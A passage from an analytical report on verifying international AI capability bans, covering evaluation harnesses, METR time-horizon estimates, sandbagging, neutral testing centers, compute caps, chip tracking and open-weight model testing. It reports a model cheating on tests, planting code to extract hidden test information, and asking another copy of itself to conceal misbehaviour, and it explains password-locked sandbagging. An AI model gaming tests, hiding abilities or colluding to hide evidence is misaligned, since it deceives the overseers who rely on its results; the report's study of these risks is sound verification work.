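OpenAI had found the same effect in July (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI investigated because the low score puzzled it. A prover under a capability ban would know just as well which settings suit its model, but it would want the low score, so it would have no reason to correct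 the testers.

The rules for counting results can matter as much as the harness. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often in these tests than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic harness. In one task it planted code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests that would grade its work. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

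| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable |

Suppose a treaty banned any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. The central estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol would be within the limit by METR's standard method, but above it by either of the other two. Excluding the cheating might also be a mistake if the ban concerns cyberattacks, because a model that finds and exploits flaws in the software around it shows much of the skill the ban is meant to cover.

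METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. A verifier could hardly accept such scores from the state it suspected. Confidence intervals can be wide even in evaluations with fewer problems. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a confidence interval from 75 to 350 minutes.

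### Hidden abilities

Sandbagging is underperformance intended to hide an ability, which nobody in those examples was trying to do. The developer can arrange it, or the model can do it without the developer's help.

Harack and colleagues give the example of a developer that trains a model to show a forbidden ability only after receiving a secret password. Without the password, the model's scores look ordinary. Attempts to elicit the ability may also fail, because they often work by strengthening hints of it, and a well-hidden ability may leave none. Harack and colleagues are unsure whether even skilled inspectors with full access would catch the deception.

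One possible check is to train small models with the prover's own algorithm on data known to be clean, use them to estimate how well a large model should perform, and compare that estimate with the submitted model's performance. But this would require access to the training algorithm, which Harack and colleagues think may be the most sensitive thing the prover has. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that for sufficiently advanced systems, it may be impossible to prove that a test has drawn out enough of a model's ability despite sandbagging.

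A model that underperforms only in tests needs some way to recognize them. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment, though METR's account gives no figure for how often this happened. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. None of this is evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol underperformed on purpose, and the cheating that METR recorded tended to raise its score. But a model that reasons about how testers grade it has part of what it would need to lower its score deliberately.

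METR found the model's visible misconduct partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behavior. A later model with a cleaner record could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection. METR writes that a traditional pre-release test can't settle this question, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

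It also credits OpenAI for not training its models against their chains of thought, since such training might teach them to conceal their intentions. A verifier reading a rival model's reasoning would have to know whether the rival had also avoided this training, because without knowing that, harmless-looking reasoning would be poor evidence that the model was safe.

Sandbagging reduces the value of a clean test result, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival's model can attack a grid. Its test exposes the ability in 60% of models that have it and never gives a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to 9%. But if the rival can hide the ability so well that the test would expose it only 5% of the time, the same result lowers the chance only to 19%. The verifier therefore cannot tell how much it has learned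 from a clean result unless it knows how well the rival can hide the ability.

### Secrets on both sides

Full access to the weights would help the verifier elicit the model's capabilities, but it would also let the verifier copy the model. The prover might lose an expensive commercial product or a military system. If the model proved able to attack a power grid, the inspection would have given that ability to a second state.

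The verifier also has secrets to protect, because a serious test of weapons knowledge may contain dangerous information and a realistic grid test may draw on weaknesses in real equipment. A prover with a copy of the test could also prepare its model to fail those particular tasks without removing the forbidden ability. Harack and colleagues therefore recommend building the testing equipment in the open while each state keeps at least some of its test questions private.

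A secret test can also be used for spying. Harack and colleagues imagine a verifier that checks whether a military model can recognize a certain camouflage pattern. The answer could expose a weakness in the prover's forces. The prover would therefore want to read the test before allowing it to run, but reading it would make cheating easier.

Harack and colleagues offer some partial remedies. Experts from neutral states could examine the tests, or the parties could use public software to check that a private test does only what the verifier claims. The verifier could also commit to a test before learning which checks it would face, so that refusing a harmless check would look suspicious. The prover could keep the right to refuse a test, though refusing would similarly hurt its reputation. Harack and colleagues say a robust solution is beyond the scope of their work.

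### Secret tests on secret weights

Harack and colleagues' neutral data center is meant to solve the rest of the secrecy problem. Their scheme would work as follows:

1. Both states inspect the prover's data center and install monitoring to detect tampering.
2. When the prover trains or runs a model there, the equipment produces a cryptographic commitment. This is a short string calculated from the weights, code and other data. The prover can publish it without revealing the data, but cannot later produce different data that match.
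3. The prover sends the encrypted data to the neutral data center, which both states jointly guard. The verifier sends its encrypted test.
4. Computers in the neutral center recalculate the commitment. If it matches, the prover has submitted the same data that it used in its own data center.
5. The computers run the test without showing either state the other's material.
6. The center releases the result and deletes the secret data in a way that both states can check.

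The commitments would make substitution much harder. They cover code as well as weights, so there would be a mismatch if the prover submitted a model with a harness that made it forget its earlier reasoning, then used a better harness in the monitored data center. But a match would provide no information about a model on undeclared computers. It would not expose sandbagging either, since a password-locked model would arrive at the neutral center still locked.

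Agents that use outside tools are also difficult to test. Harack and colleagues say their scheme cannot by itself verify computations that use outside tools such as the internet, because the prover could move data in or out through them. Testing whether an agent could attack a grid would therefore require replicating the grid, and every other system the agent might need to reach, inside the neutral center.

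If the automatic test results were ambiguous, human assessors could enter the center, examine selected material and send out a single judgment, compliant or not. Unlike a computer, the assessors couldn't erase what they had processed, so they might have to accept a ban on working for any government or major AI company for several years. Harack and colleagues also discuss having assessors live in isolation for years, which they consider unworkable in most cases.

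Some of the parts already exist:

| Part | What it contributes | Stage of development |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic commitments | Proof that two sets of data are identical | An established technique |
| Confidential computing | A sealed area on a chip where agreed code can process private data | Available on some leading chips, but may not withstand attacks by a state |
| Network recorders | Commitments covering all traffic between computers | Built from mature technologies, but the equipment needs further research |
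| Neutral data center | A place to run the tests that neither state controls alone | A proposal in 2025, with security problems that had no publicly known robust solution |
| Reliable elicitation | Confidence that a low score means low ability | An early-stage science |

*Attestable Audits* (2025) uses confidential computing to run safety tests without exposing the model or the test data, but acknowledges that users still have to trust the hardware supplier. A company and its regulator may find that acceptable, but it is harder for rival states to accept when the supplier is based in one of them.

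The hardware may also be inadequate. In 2024 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* noted that the confidential-computing feature on Nvidia's H100 chips worked on only one chip at a time, but large models need several. Nvidia had also not designed the feature to resist advanced physical attacks, which matters because the state being tested would have the chips in its own building. In 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a shorter account of that work, *Summary*, which still warned that existing chips might not withstand a well-resourced state.

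The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* similarly concludes that confidential computing can already support some checks but probably can't keep secrets from every state. Among experts consulted on verification equipment for use between states, the most optimistic estimated that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought the task was impossible.

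Harack and colleagues think network recorders could be ready sooner than new chips, perhaps after several months of focused work, because the recorders can use simpler components that both states can inspect or manufacture together. Even if that estimate is right, the recorders would solve the problems of identity and secrecy but would not make the tests any better at drawing out a model's abilities.

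### Testing before harm

The main argument for capability bans is that a test can find a dangerous model before anyone uses it. If the harm is one a state cannot reverse, an imperfect warning could be more useful than a complete investigation afterward.

A positive result can also be strong evidence. If a model cuts the power on a realistic replica grid several times, and the commitments show that it is the prover's model, the prover can't attribute the result to a failure of elicitation. The prover could still dispute the replica's realism by arguing that a real grid has better defenses.

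To verify compliance, however, testers must show that a model lacks the banned ability. They would have to rule out every prompt, tool, harness and round of further training that might bring it out. They can try many of these, and repeated failure by capable testers is some evidence that the ability is absent. That evidence is weaker when the state being tested has chosen the model, knows it much better than the testers do, and benefits if they fail.

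Negotiators could respond by setting the test threshold well below the level of ability they fear. But METR's highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was more than 20 times its lowest. A margin large enough to cover that spread would ban many useful, harmless models, and a sandbagging model could still score below the lower threshold. Harack and colleagues suggest capping model size somewhat below that of the smallest model experts think could be a serious threat. This would reduce the need to trust the test, although the cap would need frequent revision as training methods improved.

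MIRI writes that, as of 2026, AI capabilities were advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them, but that evaluators might catch up if an international agreement slowed development. States would therefore have to sign the agreement before they had the tests needed to verify it fully.

Capability bans are much more practical when the developer wants the testers to succeed. Allies that fear the same accident, or a company that wants to know whether its own model is dangerous, can share the best settings and correct a misleadingly low score, as OpenAI did with ARC-AGI-3. A rival that wants to keep a forbidden model would do neither. The same ban could therefore be a reasonable safety rule within an alliance but a weak arms-control measure between adversaries.

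Even a cooperative test can't prevent a violation if the prover has already finished training the model. Tests during training could reveal a dangerous ability while there was still time to stop. Harack and colleagues expect that these tests would have to be automatic, quick and cheap because the verifier would run them many times. Such tests would allow little of the patient elicitation needed to reveal a hidden ability.

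## Computing power as a stand-in for capability

Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it, and a rival can manipulate the tests that come afterward. Many proposed agreements therefore limit the computing used in training, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Bigger training runs have generally produced more capable models, so a cap on FLOP is a rough cap on capability. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a draft treaty written at MIRI. They would prefer to limit what the trained system can do, but they call computing "an available proxy".

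Computing power is an appealing proxy for capability because a verifier can count chips. The largest training runs occupy thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and those chips need megawatts of power and buildings with heavy cooling. Few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that only ASML builds the most advanced chip-printing machines, three firms make the high-speed memory, and TSMC fabricates almost all of the advanced processors.

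Baker and colleagues considered tracking electricity, algorithms or data instead of computing power. Electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms and data take up too little space to track easily. They also expect a list of data centers to reveal fewer of a state's secrets than a description of what runs inside them. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, although such a list could help an enemy choose targets.

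### From FLOP to chips

The MIRI draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no approval. The draft would also cap further training at 10^23 FLOP for models that already existed when the treaty took effect.

An Nvidia H100, the chip most proposals use as a reference, can perform nearly 10^15 operations per second at a common level of precision. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a reasonable estimate is 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 per day. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days.

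| Training FLOP | Chip-days | Chips needed to finish in 29 days | Where proposals use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 290 | 10 | Monitoring starts in the MIRI draft |
| 10^23 | 2,900 | 100 | The MIRI draft's cap on further training of existing models |
| 10^24 | 29,000 | 1,000 | The MIRI draft's ban |
| 10^25 | 290,000 | 10,000 | A ban in one other proposal, licensing in two more |
| 10^27 | 29 million | 1 million | A ban in the two proposals that license runs from 10^25 |

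Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI bans, four of which set a numerical limit on the computing power used in training. Those limits differ by a factor of a thousand because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low limit of 10^24 operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that amount to train its V3 model, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025.

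One argument for regulating computing is that a large run, which might fill a huge data center for months, takes long enough to notice. A low limit weakens this argument, because a data center with 100,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, and an inspector who visited monthly could easily miss it. The MIRI draft therefore calls for continuous monitoring inside declared sites, and for switching chips off wherever the monitoring isn't good enough.

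### Finding the chips

The draft would require states to put every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, in a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would take two years to reach 10^24. They assume faster, less precise arithmetic than the table above uses. At the table's rate, reaching 10^24 FLOP would take five years.

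A chip registry would record where each chip is, starting at the factory. This is fairly practical for new chips because few factories make them. Finding chips already sold is harder. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organization Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to a company. Its separate catalog of large data centers, which didn't try to include smaller ones, covers only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. A state that secretly held them all in one network could perform 10^27 FLOP in 29 days. That is an extreme upper bound, since the missing chips probably have many owners.

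Satellites can look for the buildings, but only the large ones stand out:

| Chips in one place | Power | What shows from outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 290 days |

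The descriptions are from Koopmanschap and Barten and rely heavily on one image-analysis program, which found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better. But these results depend on nobody hiding anything, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Electricity records could help, but the verifier would need its rival's power companies to cooperate, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a 100-chip cluster.

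A thousand chips, which satellites would probably miss, could therefore break the MIRI limit in a month but would need 79 years to break a limit of 10^27 FLOP. A loose ban is much easier to check from space than a strict one, which is a problem if safety requires the strict one.

Some hiding places for data centers would create new evidence. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines one such option and says it is unclear whether anyone could build undersea sites large enough to train leading models. Baker and colleagues add that very few companies have experience with such sites, so a state that hired one would give more outsiders a chance to report it.

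Satellites can narrow the search, but inspectors still have to visit suspicious sites. Koopmanschap and Barten classify most of the checks that Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2024 as working at this level. These checks include satellite and aerial images, power monitoring, financial intelligence, whistleblowers, and inspections of chip factories and suspect sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, adds equipment on and around the chips, cryptographic proof of training, and re-running declared work. States could try some of the simpler checks before any treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that they could do so through export controls, with video inspections of foreign data centers, comparisons of a buyer's declared use with its line of business, and audits of the computing that cloud companies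 rent out.

### Proving what a chip did

A chip in a declared building may be training a banned model or running a permitted one, and the building looks the same. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to tell. His scheme would work as follows:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip briefly freezes it and copies whatever part of a model's weights is in its memory. The chip keeps a cryptographic commitment to that copy as a fingerprint. The random timing prevents the owner from swapping in harmless weights just before a copy.
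2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and weights saved along the way.
3. Inspectors select chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for physical tampering and read the fingerprints. A state that doesn't want foreigners in its data center could send the selected chips to a neutral site.
4. For each fingerprint, the owner must produce a transcript that would lead to those weights. The two sides test it together without showing the verifier the underlying data.
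5. If the transcript is genuine, the verifier can check it against the treaty. The rule could concern total FLOP, but it could also concern the training data or the finished model's test scores.

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip, because they can pick a sample at random. Suppose 1% of a state's chips took part in a forbidden run. Inspectors who examined 230 random chips would have a 90% chance of picking at least one that took part. If each chip saved a fingerprint every ten days on average, about 5% would have saved none in a given month, so inspectors would need to examine about 240 chips for the same chance of picking one that took part and saved a fingerprint.

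Shavit estimated how many chip inspections would be needed in a future world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end would require about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

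Enforcing the MIRI limit would require a larger agency. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP and 20.2 million chips as fast as an H100, Shavit's formula gives about 1.5 million inspections a year, which would require roughly 1,500 inspectors. Even then, the 90% chance of detection applies only to runs that reach twice the limit, because a fingerprint saved before a run passes the limit doesn't show that the run continued past it.

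The scheme also depends on solving problems that Shavit left open. Researchers would need a reliable way to catch faked transcripts, and many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. The same chips do other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, and he knew of no simple way to distinguish that from training. Some chips would have to be exempt, so a clean result would cover only the chips the prover allowed the verifier to monitor.

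### Six layers of checking

Baker and colleagues propose combining six kinds of evidence, so that a cheater who defeated one would still have to defeat the others. They designed each kind to be enough to verify compliance by itself if states implemented it fully.

| Layer | What it could catch | State of development in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | A false account of what a chip ran, because the chip signs a record of its code and data | Limited versions exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them |
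| Network taps that copy data passing between chips | Work that doesn't match the declaration | The strongest version needs redesigned hardware, and the analysis is unsolved |
| Sensors for power, heat and similar signals | More computing than the declared work explains | Makers would have to produce and install them, and the analysis is unsolved |
| Whistleblower programs | Any violation that a willing employee knows about, including a hidden site | Nearly ready to use, with uncertain results |
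| Interviews with staff | Lies and inconsistent accounts | Nearly ready to use, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and projects, without the prover's consent | Already in use, with uncertain results |

The three technical layers would provide the most detail about declared chips, but they are the least finished. Researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of leading chipmakers, sometimes on small budgets. If a design flaw could not be fixed, states might have to replace the chips, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors avoid some of these problems because states could add them to existing chips and inspect each other's devices. But precise monitoring might require one device per chip, or millions in total. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler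 arrangement that records traffic where a data center connects to the outside world. It does not address undeclared chips, which would require other methods.

To deal with hidden clusters, the technical layers rely on tracking chips from the factory or on building chips that stop working without regular permission. Neither method finds chips that have already disappeared, so at first the verifier would depend mostly on people.

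People are a promising source of information because large AI projects involve so many of them. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. But a state could restrict a secret project to a few loyal employees and watch them closely, and automation may reduce how many it needs. Suppose whistleblowers, interviews and spies each had a 40% chance of exposing a project. The chance that at least one would expose it is 78% if their failures are independent, but close to 40% if the same precautions defeat all three. The six layers are only "largely" independent, and these three could easily fail together.

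Baker and colleagues reasonably reply that getting around the technical layers also takes people. Somebody has to find a flaw in the chip or alter its design, and that person may talk. But Baker and colleagues limit their claims to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A thousand chips running for 29 days could break the MIRI limit without reaching that scale.

### The same ability for fewer operations

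Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the same capability needs one ninth of the FLOP after two years and about one eightieth after four.

For the MIRI limit, this means a model that takes 29 days to train on 1,000 chips today would need only 12 chips to train in the same time four years from now. The draft lets anyone keep 16 chips undeclared, which would be enough to train that model.

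The factor of three is an average over past years, and small differences in the rate compound quickly. The table shows how many chips would match today's 10^24 FLOP run in 29 days. The rates of two and five are only for comparison.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed after two years | Chips needed after four years | Time until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 250 | 63 | 6 years |
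| 3 times | 111 | 12 | 3.8 years |
| 5 times | 40 | 2 | 2.6 years |

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing required by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A treaty body might get little warning of the next such invention.

Developers can also get around a limit without better algorithms, for example by spreading training over many small sites. Sixty-three clusters of 16 chips could do the work of a thousand chips if the connections between them were good enough. This would violate the MIRI draft, which treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, but an inspector at any single site would find a permitted number of chips. Chip tracking and whistleblowers would still be useful, but satellites would be nearly useless.

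Developers can also get more capability from a model by using more computing after training. A model often gives better answers if its operator lets it reason for longer or make more attempts, and a limit on training doesn't cover those operations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and point to OpenAI's o-series models as an early sign of it. They think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work.

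Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. The draft counts only operations that adjust a model's parameters, so the computing that went into the stronger model would not count toward the small model's total. At least 50 existing models trained above the limit could serve as the stronger model, and developers have published the weights of many of them.

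### Lower limits, restricted research and more chips

A treaty could lower the limit as efficiency improves, but every reduction would make the smallest forbidden cluster smaller and harder to find. In the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the limit immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep it lower. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail before the monitoring of known ones, because a small cluster in a declared building is no harder to watch than a large one.

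Lower limits also expose more secrets. The draft requires the state to show officials all the training code and data for every run above 10^22 FLOP. If the monitoring threshold fell along with the ban's limit, those officials would read the work of many more laboratories, most of it harmless.

Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training, training across scattered sites, and better chips. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, which might be few enough to monitor through interviews, employment records and auditors inside high-risk organizations. However, they admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different approach to AI unnoticed. This is a serious problem for the whole strategy, because negotiators choose computing power for being easy to count, but the limit stays meaningful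 only if they can also control what researchers discover, which is very hard to measure.

Covering more chips would help for a while, and the draft discusses lowering the 16-chip rule to eight. If efficiency kept improving, though, the treaty would eventually have to cover consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and consider it morally undesirable. Shavit also rejects monitoring people's personal computers.

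Baker and colleagues do not expect a fixed limit to last indefinitely. They suggest using verification to watch the most advanced models, so that governments can learn about new abilities and prepare defenses before those abilities spread. This goal is more modest than permanent prevention but more realistic, because at a threefold yearly gain, the 16-chip rule and the 10^24 limit would work together for only a little under four years.

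### What the number leaves out

Verification could make a state confident that its rival has done no training run above 10^24 FLOP since the treaty began, but the state still wouldn't know whether the rival has a model that can attack an electricity grid.

Two laboratories might each use 5 × 10^23 FLOP, one to train a model on medical scans and the other to train one on software flaws and manuals for grid equipment. An inspector could tell the two runs apart by looking at the data, but judging the content of the work would raise the secrecy problems that counting FLOP was supposed to avoid. The draft's possible exemptions for medicine and self-driving vehicles require the same kind of judgment. The rival might also not need a new run, because it could further train a model from before the treaty on grid attacks with less than 10^23 FLOP.

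A verified limit on training compute is still evidence about capability if only models from much larger runs have shown the feared ability. A rival that has kept to the limit probably lacks that ability, unless it has an older model with it. But this evidence gets weaker each year as smaller runs produce better models, and a verifier can measure how much weaker only by testing models below the limit. The MIRI draft provides for such tests on models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so even a treaty based on counting operations would need capability tests to keep its limits up to date.

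## Open-weight models and closed state programs

A state can test the capabilities of an open-weight model without asking anyone, because the developer publishes the weights. A government that wants to know whether a rival's model can attack an electricity grid can download the model and test it. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls. Outsiders may be able to send it questions as customers, or they may not know it exists.

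Chinese developers have embraced open release, as The Straits Times reported in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Leading American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have largely kept their strongest models behind services they control. A capability ban would therefore work very differently in China and the United States, the two countries whose agreement matters most.

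| What a rival wants to know | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| What can it do? | Any state can test it | Only testers the developer admits can test it fully |
| What is it doing now? | Whoever runs a copy may keep logs, but nobody has all of them | The operator can log everything |
| Who is using it? | Nobody has a complete list | The operator can keep one |
| Can anyone withdraw it? | No | The operator can switch it off |

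### What publication makes permanent

A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and take the model offline. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in July 2026, explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights. Anyone can keep a copy on a private system, pass it on, and remove its safeguards. Release also has benefits, since users can run the model without sending data to the developer and researchers can study it directly.

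Governments already have trouble following copies of open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that businesses across the American economy were using Chinese open-weight models, but that much of this use was hard to track. Even a model's origin can be unclear. In March the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model, with some government funding. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, the model's configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. An outsider who could only send the model questions would have found this much harder to discover.

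A developer can suddenly take a closed model offline for everyone, which it could not do with published weights. The Executive Brief's *GLM-5.2 crushes GPT-5.5 on long-horizon coding, costs 1/6th on API*, a business newsletter article, describes an American directive of June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic responded by taking the affected models offline for everyone. A foreign tester who relies on a customer account could easily lose access in the same way.

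If a company published a model able to attack a grid, a foreign government that downloaded it for testing would also breach the capability clause in the grid example. The company's government could order the company to delete the weights, but copies abroad would remain. Negotiators would need an exemption for testers and a rule about copies that no government controls.

### Tests without permission

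The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, has been testing Chinese models in this way since at least September 2025. Its first evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI found that the DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. Two months later, it judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, to be the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models.

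CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how CAISI tested an open-weight model from Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI. Z.ai released the model on June 16, and CAISI published its results about three weeks later. CAISI downloaded the weights from a public site and ran them on its own cloud servers, using Z.ai's recommended settings. To check its setup, it reproduced the scores Z.ai had reported on two public tests.

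Publishing a model's weights removes several of the obstacles to testing a closed rival. Testers know which file they have, can run it as often as they can afford, and can train it further. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack, using 100 million tokens (small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's closed models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At those prices, 500 attempts would cost about $42,500 with the closed models and $600 with DeepSeek's. Testing also exposes no further secrets in the weights, because the developer has already published them.

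Running the model privately also keeps the test questions from the developer, with one possible exception. In November, Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* described a finding by the research firm Cohere Labs that a model from the Chinese company Alibaba occasionally tried to send a short line of text to an Alibaba server. This happened in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks, and several security companies thought it was more likely an accident in training than a deliberate backdoor. A government tester would still be wise to disconnect the model from the internet.

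Evaluators of open-weight models still benefit from the developer's help. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a prompt published by its developer, Z.ai, and the model scored 5–10% lower without it. A developer trying to hide an ability would not publish such a prompt.

CAISI (2026) found a larger effect of commercial interest when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro that spring. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier. On nine benchmarks that CAISI had committed to in advance, covering five fields and including some non-public tests, it was about eight months behind. Companies selling a product pick tests on which it does well. Under a capability ban, self-reported scores would instead understate what a model can do.

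To combine scores from different tests, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then reports ability on a scale where every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that GPT-5.5 would solve half the time, DeepSeek's model would succeed about 7% of the time. This figure depends on the assumption that a single number can describe a model's ability, which is more useful for ranking models than for a ban on one particular skill.

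### Four months behind, or eight

UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro only on cyber skills. The first part of the evaluation had 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or taking apart unfamiliar code. Eighteen needed some technical background but little security experience, 25 were at apprentice level, 19 were at practitioner level, and eight were suited to an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as one released five months before it.

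In the second part, the models attacked simulated computer networks. The main one, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier.

UK AISI concluded that recent open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro's result on the network test "The Last Ones" suggests a longer lag. It did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading cyber models. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or lost track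 of a long plan.

The simulated network is the closest of these tests to a grid attack, but it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. A government could not use the 4-to-7-month figure to assess biological weapons risks, for example.

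Other testers found different gaps, sometimes for the same model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports an Epoch AI estimate for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. The table shows the number of months between a model's release and the release of closed models at a similar level.

| Model | Tester | What the tests covered | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields | About 8 |
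| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

Some tests show no gap between open-weight and closed models. The Israeli firm A Security had seven models look for planted flaws in newly built web applications that none of the models could have seen in training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws and GLM-5.3 found 86%, matching or beating five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The test didn't include Anthropic's models.

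Months are also a poor unit for a treaty, because a short delay can separate a model that has a dangerous ability from one that doesn't. In July the British and American institutes together tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in 41 tasks the model never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, running code of its choice on the target. The leading models averaged 20 out of 41. But Kimi K3 completed another test, "The Last Ones", once in ten attempts, so whether it would have passed a treaty's limit depends on which test the negotiators had chosen.

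### What the published models leave out

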